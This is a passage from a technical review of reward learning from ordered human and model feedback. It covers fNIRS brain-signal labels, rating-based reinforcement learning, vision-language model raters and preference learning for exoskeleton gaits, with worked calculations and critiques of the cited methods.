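The binary label is 0 for optimal behaviour and 1 for everything after the point of failure. The three-class label divides the failures into sub-optimal (1) and worst-case (2). A sub-optimal spacecraft often landed outside the flags, while a worst-case one crashed. An optimal bird often cleared more than 15 pipes, a sub-optimal one 5 to 15, and a worst-case one 5 or fewer.

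The continuous label measures how far the agent's action was from what good policies would have done. Since a task can have several good solutions, the researchers compared each action with those of ten near-optimal policies and averaged the ten errors. For the robot, the error is the Euclidean distance between the two movements. For the two games, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the agent's chosen action is assigned probability 1, this reduces to −log π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the good policy gives to the action. The error is 0.11 for an action with a probability of 0.9 under the good policy, and 2.30 for one with a probability of 0.1.

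The continuous label is produced by a different rule from the three classes, so it is not just a finer version of them. If a model predicts the error better than the classes, the difference in rules could be the reason, rather than the extra detail.

The order of the classes is also less certain for the robot than for the games. The sub-optimal robot moved smoothly to the wrong place, while the worst-case robot moved abruptly and sometimes dropped or threw the block, so the failures differ in kind as well as in severity. A viewer might barely notice the smooth mistake, or might find it more annoying than the clumsy one. Either way, the brain's response to sub-optimal behaviour might not lie between its responses to optimal and worst-case behaviour, and a model that assumed it did could perform worse.

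All three labels describe the agent's behaviour, not the participant's opinion of it. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a later paper, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, that the labels may not match what the participant thought. EMPATHIC's payments at least gave viewers a reason to care about each outcome.

### Features and models

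The headband recorded light at two wavelengths on the left and right of the forehead. The researchers cut the recordings into windows, generally 5 to 7 seconds long, and gave each window the label that applied at its end. They summarised each of eight signals by its mean, standard deviation, slope, intercept, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how heavy the extremes are), giving 48 features per window.

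They trained four standard kinds of model on these features: a support-vector machine, k-nearest neighbours, a random forest and a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network). In their usual form, all four treat class labels as unordered. The paper describes no threshold model, boundary loss or other method that uses the ranking, so the three-class models almost certainly had no information that sub-optimal lies between optimal and worst-case. Only the regressors were trained on an ordered target.

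Some conditions had short episodes, which left certain classes with few examples. The researchers balanced the classes by randomly discarding examples of the most common one, and they acknowledge that losing data probably hurt performance. Balancing also changes the meaning of a predicted probability. If failures make up 20 per cent of real behaviour but half of the training data, a predicted failure probability of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 0.2. A developer who wanted to use the expected score as a reward would have to correct for this first.

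### Scores against chance

Santaniello and colleagues measured classification performance with the F1 score. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct) and recall (the share of that class's examples that the model finds). They gave chance performance as 0.50 for two classes and 0.33 for three. For the regressors they used R², the share of the variation in the error that the model explains. A model that always predicts the average has an R² of 0.

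| Test data | Two classes (F1) | Three classes (F1) | Continuous error (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Same person, model trained on that person | 0.79 | 0.75 | not reported |
| Same people, model trained on a group | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.77 passive, 0.81 active |
| New person | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.01 (Lunar Lander, active) |
| New person after calibration | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.23 (Lunar Lander, active) |

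The F1 scores in the last three rows are the neural network's averages over the six conditions. Group scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.72 with two classes and from 0.35 to 0.51 with three. Participants described watching the bird and the spacecraft as "boring", and the researchers suggest that low engagement weakened the signal in passive conditions. The three-class scores for Flappy Bird are consistent with this, at 0.35 for the passive version and 0.51 for the active one. But for the robot and the spacecraft, the passive versions had higher three-class scores than the active ones.

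In the group models, going from two classes to three lowered F1 from 0.66 to 0.45. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the brain signals contain nothing about how bad a failure is. Part of the drop comes from the lower chance level. Mäkelä and Ruotsalo (2026), in *fNIRSAtlas*, a benchmark of 23 fNIRS classification tasks, use Cohen's kappa to compare tasks with different numbers of classes. Kappa is

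κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect predictions. Putting F1 in place of accuracy gives a rough equivalent here. The models trained on one person then score 0.58 with two classes and 0.63 with three, so the three-class models did slightly better. The group models score 0.32 and 0.17. After calibration to a new person, both score about 0.11.

Correcting for chance still does not show whether a model can tell the two kinds of failure apart. A model might correctly separate optimal from failing behaviour 66 per cent of the time but choose between sub-optimal and worst-case at random, with equal probability. With equal numbers of each class, it would classify 66 per cent of optimal windows and 33 per cent of each kind of failure correctly, for an average of 44 per cent. Its accuracy would be 22 points lower than on the two-class task, even though it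 separates success from failure equally well in both.

The group models' score of 0.45 is almost what this coin-tossing model would achieve. The group scores are therefore consistent with models that cannot distinguish levels of severity, although they do not prove this. The one-person models are more encouraging, because a coin-tossing model with 79 per cent on the two-class task would get 53 per cent on the three-class task, well below their score of 0.75.

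### Which classes the models confuse

Santaniello and colleagues mention that some three-class models struggled to distinguish adjacent classes, but they do not report how many errors were between adjacent classes. A confusion matrix would show this, because it counts how often each true class (row) was predicted as each class (column). The table shows invented matrices for two models, each tested on 100 windows per class. Each cell of the table gives the number of windows predicted as optimal, sub-optimal and worst-case, in that order.

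| True class | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 50, 40, 10 | 50, 10, 40 |
| Sub-optimal | 25, 50, 25 | 25, 50, 25 |
| Worst-case | 10, 40, 50 | 40, 10, 50 |

Both models have an accuracy of 50 per cent and an average F1 of 0.51, but model A confuses optimal and worst-case behaviour 20 times, and model B does so 80 times. An agent trained on model B's predictions would often receive the worst reward for its best behaviour.

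Adjacent errors make up 87 per cent of all errors for model A and 47 per cent for model B. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, the figure would be 67 per cent, because every error on the middle class is adjacent. With only three classes, finding that most errors were adjacent would therefore mean little. The informative cells are the two corners, which count optimal mistaken for worst-case and worst-case mistaken for optimal.

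*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier short paper by the same group, reports that the models had some difficulty separating the middle class from the other two, with average scores of 76 per cent for optimal, 67 for sub-optimal and 72 for worst-case behaviour. Mostly adjacent errors would produce this pattern. In the invented matrices, the middle class has the lowest F1 in model A (0.43, against 0.54 for the others) and the highest in model B (0.59, against 0.47). However, the middle class could also score lowest because sub-optimal behaviour is more varied. The earlier scores are far above the later paper's group average, so the later models may have made different errors.

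The same matrix would show whether the models had learned anything about severity. Among the failures that a model correctly classifies as failures, researchers could count how often it picks the right kind and compare that rate with 50 per cent. The data set already has both binary and three-class labels, so they could also retrain the network with a sign term or a boundary loss and see which cells change.

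### New people and overlapping windows

No model trained on one person could predict performance from another person's signals. Group models did little better on people left out of training, with average scores slightly below chance. A model can score below chance by overusing one class, without having learned the opposite of the truth. On three balanced classes, a model that gives the same answer for every window has an average F1 of only 0.17.

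To calibrate the group classifiers, the researchers trained them further on about 20 per cent of the new person's balanced data. They report relative gains of 17 per cent for two classes and 41 per cent for three. The three-class average rose from 0.29 to 0.41, which is still only 0.08 above chance, and the two-class average ended 0.05 above chance. Some of the three-class gain may come from the classifiers no longer overusing one class. The regressors received 30 per cent of the new person's data, and the researchers considered the result good enough to use only in active Lunar Lander, where R² was 0.23.

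The gap between familiar and new people has two possible explanations. One is that brain signals differ greatly from person to person, which makes poor transfer common in this field. The other is that the scores on familiar people are too high. A new window generally began every 1 to 2 seconds, so a 6-second window could share 5 seconds of data with the next one. Both would usually have the same label, because a failure lasts until the end of the episode. If one window is in the training data and its neighbour is in the test data, a model can succeed by recognising that stretch of the recording, without learning what a reaction to failure looks like. The paper gives the proportions of its data split but not how it handled overlapping windows.

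Khan, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification*, found signs of this problem in recordings of 38 people in a driving simulator. Overlapping windows gave the highest accuracy when the windows were split at random. Windows without overlap did better when the model was tested on people absent from training, but the best accuracy was only 56 per cent. The one-person score of 0.75 and the regressors' R² of about 0.8 may therefore be inflated. Testing the model on whole unseen episodes from people in its training data would separate the two explanations.

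The guidelines *Best practices for fNIRS publications* warn that physical activity and emotion change blood flow in the scalp, and that a classifier can exploit these changes. This is also a problem in the active conditions, where someone about to crash a spacecraft may press the keys faster, and a model could detect the effort instead of the judgement. Santaniello and colleagues used a probe designed to suppress scalp signals, which reduces this risk.

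### Guiding a simulated robot

The 2025 study left connecting its models to a learning agent as the next step. The same researchers' 2026 follow-up used recordings from 21 people to guide a simulated robot as it learned to pick up and place a block. For the classifiers, the method looked up a typical value for the predicted class, weighted it by the model's confidence and used the result to adjust the robot's learning. This converted classes that were unordered during training into numbers, so the distances between them then affected the robot's learning.

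No type of label worked best with every set of recordings. With passive recordings, the continuous error worked best for adjusting the robot's estimates of each action's future reward. With active recordings, two and three classes both beat the continuous error. When the researchers pooled the recordings, two classes worked best. Adding the brain signal to the reward itself made little or no difference with any label, so the experiment is little help in deciding which label makes the best reward model.

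Santaniello and colleagues attribute the generally weak results of the three-class labels to noisier predictions, which had F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.50, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 for two classes. They support this by noting that a noise setting of 0.5 lowered the two-class results on passive and pooled data to the three-class level. But the noise setting is the probability of flipping a prediction, so at 0.5 the two-class predictions carry no information about the true class. On those data, the three-class predictions therefore seem to have helped the robot no more than random guesses would have.

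The follow-up also used only recorded reactions. Participants had responded to an earlier agent or to their own control of the robot, and never saw how the new robot used their feedback.

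## Ratings of behaviour clips (rating-based reinforcement learning)

If people rate an agent's behaviour directly, nobody has to decode their faces or brain activity. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed people one short clip of an agent at a time and asked them to rate it from 0 to n − 1. With n = 4, the levels could be "very bad", "bad", "good" and "very good". The loss is ordinary multiclass cross-entropy, whose formula does not include the order of the levels. The order is built into the model because it computes the probabilities of all the levels from a single number for each clip.

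### From rewards to levels

The reward model assigns a reward to every action in a clip. The clip's return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted. The method rescales the returns so that the lowest-scoring clip in the data has a normalised return R of 0 and the highest has 1. Boundaries 0 = B_0 ≤ B_1 ≤ … ≤ B_n = 1 divide this range, and level i covers the interval from B_i to B_(i+1).

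White and colleagues chose the boundaries so that the number of clips in each interval equals the number people assigned to that level. For example, someone might rate ten clips, giving five a 0, three a 1 and two a 2. The method sorts the clips by predicted return, from lowest to highest, and places B_1 halfway between the fifth and sixth returns and B_2 halfway between the eighth and ninth. A strict rater and a generous one therefore get different boundaries. The counts match even if some clips are in the wrong interval, and training has to correct those errors by changing the rewards.

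The rescaling makes the method sensitive to extreme clips. If nine clips have returns between 0 and 10 and a tenth has a return of 100, the nine are rescaled to between 0 and 0.1, where the model can barely distinguish them.

The probability of level i is

Q_i = exp(−k (R − B_i)(R − B_(i+1))) / Σ exp(−k (R − B_j)(R − B_(j+1))), summed over j = 0, …, n − 1.

The product (R − B_i)(R − B_(i+1)) is negative when R is inside the level's interval and positive when it is outside, so the level whose interval contains R always has the highest probability. The constant k reflects how consistent the ratings are. A large k puts nearly all the probability on one or two levels, and a small k spreads it over more levels.

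For example, suppose there are four levels with boundaries at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, k = 30, and a clip has R = 0.6. The model assigns the highest probability to level 2. The table gives the loss for each rating a person could give the clip, and the slope of that loss, which is how fast it rises as R increases.

| Person's rating | Predicted probability | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 7.03 | 28.6 |
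| 1 | 0.168 | 1.78 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 0.752 | 0.28 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 2.53 | −16.4 |

Training moves R down when the slope is positive and up when it is negative. A rating of 0 pushes the return down about twice as hard as a rating of 1.

### Why distance already counts

The reason is visible in the odds between neighbouring levels. Their exponents share the factor R − B_(i+1), so

log(Q_(i+1) / Q_i) = k (R − B_(i+1)) [(R − B_i) − (R − B_(i+2))] = k (B_(i+2) − B_i)(R − B_(i+1)).

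Two adjacent levels are equally likely when R is exactly on the boundary between them, and the odds shift towards the upper level as R rises. The level that contains R is the most likely, and the probabilities decrease with each step away from it in either direction. Like other single-peaked models, this model therefore fits poorly to clips that divide opinion.

The slope of the loss has a simple form too. Write m_i for the midpoint of level i's interval, (B_i + B_(i+1))/2. Expanding the product in the exponent gives a term −kR² that is the same for every level and cancels. What remains is a logit of 2k m_i R − k B_i B_(i+1), which is a straight line in R. The derivative of cross-entropy for a clip rated y is then

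d(loss)/dR = 2k (M − m_y), where M = Σ Q_i m_i.

M is the average of the level midpoints, weighted by the model's probabilities, and equals 0.602 in the example. The midpoint of level 0 is 0.125, so the slope for a rating of 0 is 60 × (0.602 − 0.125) = 28.6. This calculation holds the boundaries and the rescaling fixed, although both change as the reward model learns.

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, overlook this property when they criticise the earlier method, which several of them had helped to develop. They write that cross-entropy "treats each rating class independently" and ignores that a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. This is correct for a network with a free logit for each level, such as EMPATHIC's, but in the earlier method no level has its own logit. Level 0 becomes more likely only if the return falls, and as it falls,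 level 1 first becomes more likely than level 2. They also write that cross-entropy penalises only misclassifications, but in the table even the correct rating has a loss of 0.28.

If all the intervals have the same width, the loss can be rewritten as

loss = k (R − m_y)² + log Σ exp(−k (R − m_j)²).

The first term is the squared error between the return and the midpoint of the level the person chose, so the method is much closer to regression than the name of its loss suggests.

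White and colleagues make a smaller mistake about their formula when they state that each level's probability is highest with R at the midpoint of its interval and falls steadily on both sides. This cannot be true of the lowest level, because its midpoint is below the average M for every value of R, so lowering R always makes that level more likely. Similarly, raising R always makes the highest level more likely. In their illustration, with five equal levels and k = 30, the lowest level has a probability of 0.76 at its midpoint of 0.1 and 0.92 at R = 0.

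The mistake is harmless, and the true behaviour is better for a reward model. If the top level did peak at its midpoint, training would pull the returns of the best clips back towards those of merely good ones. For clips rated in a middle level, the loss does draw all the returns towards roughly the same value, so it does little to rank one "good" clip above another. White and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest learning the reward from ratings first, then refining it with comparisons.

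### Rating clips and comparing them

The main alternative to rating clips is to show people two clips and ask which is better. White and colleagues recruited 20 people with no experience of the tasks to try both methods. Seven taught a simulated cheetah to run, seven taught a simulated swimmer and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds and 30 minutes comparing pairs of them, in random order.

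Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons or better, and often learned faster early on. With ratings, one participant's cheetah ended with a reward below −10, while most of the others ended above 20. Ratings were consistently ahead among the best three participants in each task, but this is weaker evidence because White and colleagues chose those participants after the fact. The hopper has no suitable built-in score, so the researchers judged the backflips by eye and preferred the one learned from ratings.

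Participants gave about 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Over half an hour, that is about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons, so part of the advantage of ratings may be that there were more of them. The higher speed is still an advantage for anyone paying raters by the hour. In questionnaires, participants said that comparing was more demanding and difficult, that it left them more insecure and discouraged, and that they thought they had done better with ratings. Yet they liked the two methods equally, and one participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

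The study used only two levels, however, so it provides no evidence about order. With n = 2, the probability of a good rating reduces to σ(k (R − B_1)), an ordinary yes/no model with one threshold. The evidence for ratings over comparisons comes partly from real people, but the evidence for several ordered levels comes almost entirely from simulated raters, one expert and, later, other AI models.

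*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) adopted the rating format for a general annotation platform, with "good", "average" and "bad" as example ratings. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the rated clips to train the agent directly, by pushing its behaviour further from low-rated clips than from high-rated ones.

### An added regression term

Wu and colleagues responded to the supposed independence of the levels by adding a second loss. It converts each rating y into a target number and penalises the squared difference between that target and the clip's predicted return before rescaling. The target is

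log(1 + α Σ y), with α = 0.5,

where the sum runs over the time steps of the clip. They chose the logarithm to compress large values and keep training stable, since an untrained agent produces mostly bad clips.

The logarithm also determines how far apart the levels are. For a clip of 50 steps, a rating of 0 has a target of 0, and ratings of 1 to 5 have targets of 3.26, 3.93, 4.33, 4.62 and 4.84. The gap between the targets for 0 and 1 is almost five times as large as the gap between those for 1 and 2, and the target for 1 is nearer to the target for 5 than to the target for 0. On this reading of the formula, the regression term mostly separates the worst clips from all the others, much as a sign term would with the boundary just above the lowest level. Wu and colleagues, however, present the regression term as a way to respect the distances between ratings. Without the sum, the targets would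 be much more evenly spaced (0, 0.41, 0.69, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.25).

The combined loss has two weights, which the model learns during training:

loss = L_class / (2a²) + log a + L_reg / (2b²) + log b.

L_class is the cross-entropy, L_reg is the squared error, and a and b are learned positive numbers. A large a reduces the weight of the cross-entropy, but the log a term penalises large values. For a given L_class, the loss is lowest when a² = L_class, which gives the cross-entropy a weight of 1/(2 L_class). The same holds for b and L_reg. If the cross-entropy is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.2, their weights are 0.625 and 2.5.

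Substituting these values leaves ½ log L_class + ½ log L_reg plus a constant. Halving either loss then lowers the total by the same amount, whatever its starting size. EMPATHIC's fixed weight on the sign was a decision about which mistakes matter. The learned weights are instead larger for whichever loss is already smaller, and a developer who cares more about one kind of mistake has no direct way to prioritise it.

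Wu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to walking on four legs. They used two to six rating levels, 2,000 simulated ratings and ten runs for each configuration. The combined loss consistently outperformed the original method. With a suitable number of levels, it also outperformed agents trained on the true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It usually outperformed simpler versions too, although equal weights or regression alone did slightly better in a few cases on the pole and two-legged walker tasks.

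The added term evidently helps on these tasks, but the order of the ratings may not be the reason, since the original loss already used it. The benefit may instead come from the scale of the rewards. The original method rescales returns before comparing them with ratings, so multiplying every reward by 100 would leave its loss unchanged. The regression term fixes the scale, which could make both the reward model and the agent easier to train. One could test this by replacing the logarithmic targets with evenly spaced ones, and then with targets in a scrambled order. If the benefit remained with evenly spaced targets but disappeared with scrambled ones, order would be a better explanation than scale.

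All the ratings in the experiments also came from a program that applied fixed cut-offs to the true reward, even though the paper motivates its method by how people combine categories with a sense of distance when they rate. Beating PPO on the true reward depends on choosing a suitable number of levels for each task, which would be harder for a developer without access to the true reward.

### Settings that matter as much as the loss

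Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original method is sensitive to its settings. They varied k from 0.1 to 10 on three tasks, with two and six levels, and concluded that values near 1 are a reasonable choice. On Walker with two levels, for example, the method earned 923 at k = 1 and 839 at k = 10. A few months later, Wu and colleagues used k = 30, well outside this range, so the version they beat may not have been the strongest.

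Setting k to 1 changes the method considerably. In the earlier example, with R = 0.6 and four equal levels, the losses for ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1.53, 1.35, 1.30 and 1.38, while random guessing gives 1.39. The loss still depends on distance, but the model can never be confident because no level's probability exceeds 0.33. The average midpoint M stays between 0.43 and 0.57 for every possible return, so a rating of 2 or 3 always pushes the return up and a rating of 0 or 1 always pushes it down. When R is near the middle, the outer levels push about three times as hard as the inner ones. Training therefore rewards putting clips in the right order and depends very little on whether each return falls inside its own interval. The method still works well with this setting, which suggests that the intervals may matter less than the ranking.

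Rose and colleagues also tried another probability formula, which uses only the squared distance from R to each level's midpoint. It is identical to the original when the intervals have equal width, but otherwise it moves the point at which two neighbouring levels are equally likely. For example, with two levels and a boundary at 0.8, the midpoints are 0.4 and 0.9, so the new formula switches to the upper level at 0.65. The model would then predict the upper level for a clip with R = 0.7, which is inside the lower interval. This breaks the match between predicted and human proportions that the boundaries were meant to guarantee.

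At k = 0.1 the two formulas are nearly the same for any boundaries, because the term that separates them changes each exponent by at most 0.025. Yet their results differ widely: the cheetah with two levels earned 444 with the original formula and 354 with the new one, while the Quadruped with six levels earned 228 with the original and 615 with the new one. These gaps must come almost entirely from chance differences between training runs. Many other gaps in the study are no larger, including most of those between values of k, so its advice about k is tentative. Rose and colleagues describe the work as in progress.

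They also changed how strict the simulated rater was. On the cheetah task, they divided the range of rewards up to a maximum of 15, 20, 25 or 30 into equal levels. The original formula did best with a maximum of 25 when there were two levels and 20 when there were six, while the new formula did best with 15 in both cases. Real raters will have different standards, which nobody can tune in advance. Ordinary neural-network settings also had large effects. Changing the activation function, which shapes each unit's output, raised the reward on the cheetah task with two levels from 130 to almost 300.

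### Ratings from vision-language models

Some researchers have replaced the human rater with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro described what it was shown and then rated it, usually as bad, average or good. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings with the same kind of probability formula. Their agents outperformed agents trained with other methods that use vision-language models on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks. A real robot arm trained with their method succeeded in opening a drawer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a reward given only at the end of each demonstration and 23 per cent for imitation.

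Early in training, nearly all clips are bad, so a batch of training examples may contain no other rating. Such a batch gives no information about where to set the boundaries for "average" or "good". Luu and colleagues therefore had to make sure that every batch contained all the levels, and to give rarer levels more weight.

They also replaced cross-entropy with what they call mean absolute error, to limit the damage from wrong ratings. This loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the given level and 0 for the others, which comes to 2(1 − Q_y). Like cross-entropy, it depends only on Q_y, the predicted probability of the given level, so despite its name it does not measure how many levels a prediction is off by. The order of the levels enters only through the shared return.

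With a large k, this loss would nearly reverse the effect of distance. In the example with k = 30, its slope is 0.05 for a rating of 0 and 4.6 for a rating of 1. The distant rating would therefore have little effect on training, as if it were probably a mistake. This is sensible when a vision-language model occasionally calls an open drawer closed, but it is dangerous if the rating of 0 is the first warning of a real accident.

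However, the paper's formula has no k, which amounts to k = 1. With three equal levels, every probability then lies between 0.22 and 0.43, so cross-entropy cannot exceed 1.51. A wrong rating could not dominate training under either loss. If the code follows the printed formula, resistance to wrong ratings is a doubtful explanation for the improvement, even though this change helped more than any other in the paper's tests.

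The wrong ratings may also be of a kind that no such loss can fix. Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate the same expert runs ten times. Counting only bad and good ratings, it was right about 90 per cent of the time for sweeping a puck into a hole, but only 65 per cent for opening a drawer and 67 per cent for football. They found it reassuring that these figures varied little between trials, but errors that recur in every trial are biases, which a reward model will learn as if they were part of the task.

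In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to serve as reward models. Each model takes a video of a robot's whole attempt and assigns it a level from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of the training labels came from an automated process that paired successful videos with different instructions or cut them short. People checked the labels of the 2,831 test examples.

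A language model normally learns to output such a level through cross-entropy over possible words, which are unordered classes, so Wu and colleagues' objection applies here. Lee and colleagues instead took the order of the levels into account by selecting the version of the model with the lowest average error in levels on validation data. Their larger model had an average error of 0.67 levels, the lowest of the 22 models they tested, compared with 0.91 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

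The reward model with the lower error also led to better robot performance. On a real robot arm, training with the larger RoboReward model raised the success rate from 5 to 50 per cent at moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 80 per cent at opening a drawer. Training with the Gemini model gave final rates of 10 and 45 per cent. Training with rewards from a person, who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, gave 75 and 90 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but accurate labels with two levels evidently worked better than less accurate labels with five.

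The levels a model outputs still have to be converted into rewards. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) rescales RoboReward's output to between 0 and 1, which spaces the five levels evenly. In the rubric, an attempt at level 4 misses a single minor requirement, while one at level 3 violates a major requirement or several. With even spacing, an agent would be indifferent between a certain 4 and an equal chance of 3 or 5, but many owners of a household robot would prefer the certain 4. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) includes a setup in which a model rates task completion as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, and the expected score is used as the reward. This takes the model's uncertainty into account, but a model that splits its probability equally between 0 and 100 gives the same reward as one that puts all of it on 50.

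### How many levels

More levels carry more information per rating but are harder to use consistently. White and colleagues tested the gain in information with a simulated rater that made no mistakes, using 1,000 ratings on Walker and 2,000 on Quadruped, with ten runs each. They tested both effects together by having one of the authors rate the cheetah with two to eight levels, three times each. Luu and colleagues varied the number of levels Gemini could choose from. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues compared reward models trained on success or failure, five levels of progress, and continuous progress.

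| Study | Rater | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | simulated | Walker | more levels better; 5 and 6 beat comparisons |
| White and colleagues | simulated | Quadruped | fewer levels better; 2 and 3 beat comparisons |
| White and colleagues | one author | cheetah | 3 to 7 better than 2 or 8 |
| Luu and colleagues | Gemini | sweeping a puck | 2 best of 2, 3 and 4 |
| Luu and colleagues | Gemini | opening a drawer | 3 best of 2, 3 and 4 |
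| Lee and colleagues | simulated | three arm tasks | 5 better than 2; continuous about equal to 5 |

The Quadruped result is surprising, since a perfect rater should not become less informative with more levels. White and colleagues suspected that their evenly spaced cut-offs were the cause. In later tests by Rose and colleagues with the original formula, Quadruped instead earned more with six levels than with two at every value of k, though with very large errors. The best number of levels for Walker also changed with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It was four at the highest of four rates, six at the next two and five at the lowest. The best number under one set of training settings may therefore not be the best under another.

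Lee and colleagues' comparison is more informative about why extra levels help. With their two-level labels, an almost finished attempt received the same 0 as one that never started, while with five levels, partial progress earned some credit. Finer divisions helped very little beyond that, and they kept five levels because people find them easier to apply consistently than a continuous scale.

The drawer and puck tasks differ in a similar way, because a drawer can be half open but a puck is either in the hole or not. Gemini sometimes rated a successfully opened drawer as bad when it had two levels to choose from, and sometimes as "very bad" when it had four. Luu and colleagues recommend having the model rate a known successful run several times before choosing a scale. The same quick check would work with human raters.

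## Preferences and ordered labels for exoskeleton gaits

White and colleagues suggested learning from ratings first and refining the result with comparisons. Exoskeleton researchers had already combined the two kinds of feedback. A lower-body exoskeleton is a wearable robot that moves its user's legs, and a gait is one way of walking in it. After trying a gait, the user can label it, for example as "bad" or "good", and say whether it was better than the previous one. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used both answers to estimate how much a person would like each of 1,750 gaits. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a free software toolbox that includes this method.

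The toolbox also includes two earlier methods, from *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) and *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020). These search for each user's favourite gait, so they soon concentrate on good ones. ROIAL (region of interest active learning) also tries to learn about mediocre gaits, so it has to explore widely and needs a way to avoid gaits that users find unbearable.

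### One utility, two kinds of answer

Each gait a has a utility f(a), a latent score for how much the user likes it. The model of these utilities is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over utility functions. It gives similar gaits similar utilities, so feedback on one gait also changes the estimates for gaits like it.

The probability that the user prefers gait a to gait b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ((f(a) − f(b)) / c_p),

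and the probability that the user gives gait a the label k is

P(label k) = σ((t(k) − f(a)) / c_o) − σ((t(k−1) − f(a)) / c_o).

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model and the second is the ordered logit, each with a noise parameter. A larger c_p makes preferences less predictable, and a larger c_o does the same for labels. The lowest level has no lower threshold, and the highest has no upper one.

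Both formulas use the same f, so the method can multiply them:

P(f given all answers) ∝ P(preferences given f) × P(labels given f) × P(f).

P(f) is the Gaussian process before any feedback. The multiplication assumes that errors in different answers are independent once the utilities are known. Tucker and colleagues add a third factor for suggestions such as "I would prefer a faster gait". They treat each suggestion as a preference for a gait the user has not yet tried.

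### Two gaits that are both bad

Suppose a user prefers gait A to gait B and labels both "bad". Let the thresholds be at −1, 0 and 1, so that "bad" covers utilities from −1 to 0 and "good" covers utilities above 1. With c_p = 0.2 and c_o = 0.4, three possible pairs of utilities explain the answers as follows.

| Utilities of A and B | P(A preferred) | P(both labelled "bad") | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
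| −0.3 and −0.7 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 1.7 and 1.3 | 0.88 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| −0.7 and −0.3 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The preference does not distinguish the first row from the second, because A leads by 0.4 in both. It is evidence only about the difference in utility, and mainly about the sign of that difference. The labels make the first row about 640 times as likely as the second. They do not distinguish the first row from the third, because both gaits have the same label, but the preference makes the first about 7 times as likely as the third.

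More comparisons would not solve the first problem, because a user could rank all 1,750 gaits without revealing whether even the best one was tolerable. The Gaussian process centres the utilities on zero before any feedback, but that zero is a convention and contains no information about comfort.

### The assumption that labels are noisier

If people gave only one kind of answer, its noise parameter would mostly set the units of utility, but with two kinds, the ratio between the parameters determines how much each kind counts. In their simulations of noisy users, Li and colleagues varied the parameter for ordered labels, c_o, from 0.1 to 0.3 and the parameter for preferences, c_p, from 0.02 to 0.06. With the lowest values of both, a simulated user prefers the better of two gaits 99 per cent of the time if their utilities differ by 0.1, but places a gait that is 0.1 above a threshold on the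 correct side of it only 73 per cent of the time.

When the learning model also has c_o at five times c_p, a label can have much less influence than a preference. A "good" label for a gait exactly at the top threshold pushes its utility up only a fifth as strongly as a preference between two gaits of equal utility pushes their utilities apart. If real labels are more reliable than this value of c_o implies, the model wastes much of their information.

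Li and colleagues argue that users must remember all their past gaits to label consistently, while a preference involves only the last two. This is plausible, particularly for a newcomer who doesn't know how bad an exoskeleton gait can be. Tucker and colleagues also claim that earlier work has shown numerical scores, in which they include ordered labels, to be less reliable than preferences, but neither of the two papers they cite tested this.

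*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) studied students using Google. It inferred preferences from clicks, for example by assuming that a user who skipped one result and clicked a lower one preferred the lower one. In the first phase, these inferred preferences agreed with human judges 80.8 per cent of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5 per cent of the time. Clicks were unreliable as absolute judgments because users trusted Google's top result too much. But the study did not compare ratings with preferences, since a click is a decision about where to look next and nobody rated results on a scale.

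The other citation is *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*, a survey of algorithms that learn from comparisons. Sui, Zoghi and colleagues write in its introduction that preferences are often more reliable than absolute feedback, citing another paper. The exoskeleton papers also classify labels differently. Li and colleagues describe both preferences and ordered labels as more reliable than numerical scores, while Tucker and colleagues treat labels as an example of such scores.

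The assumption may well be right, but it needs a direct test. Researchers could have people try the same gaits twice, without telling them the gaits are repeated, and count how often their labels and preferences change. Li and colleagues list measuring label noise as future work.

### Three people in Atalante

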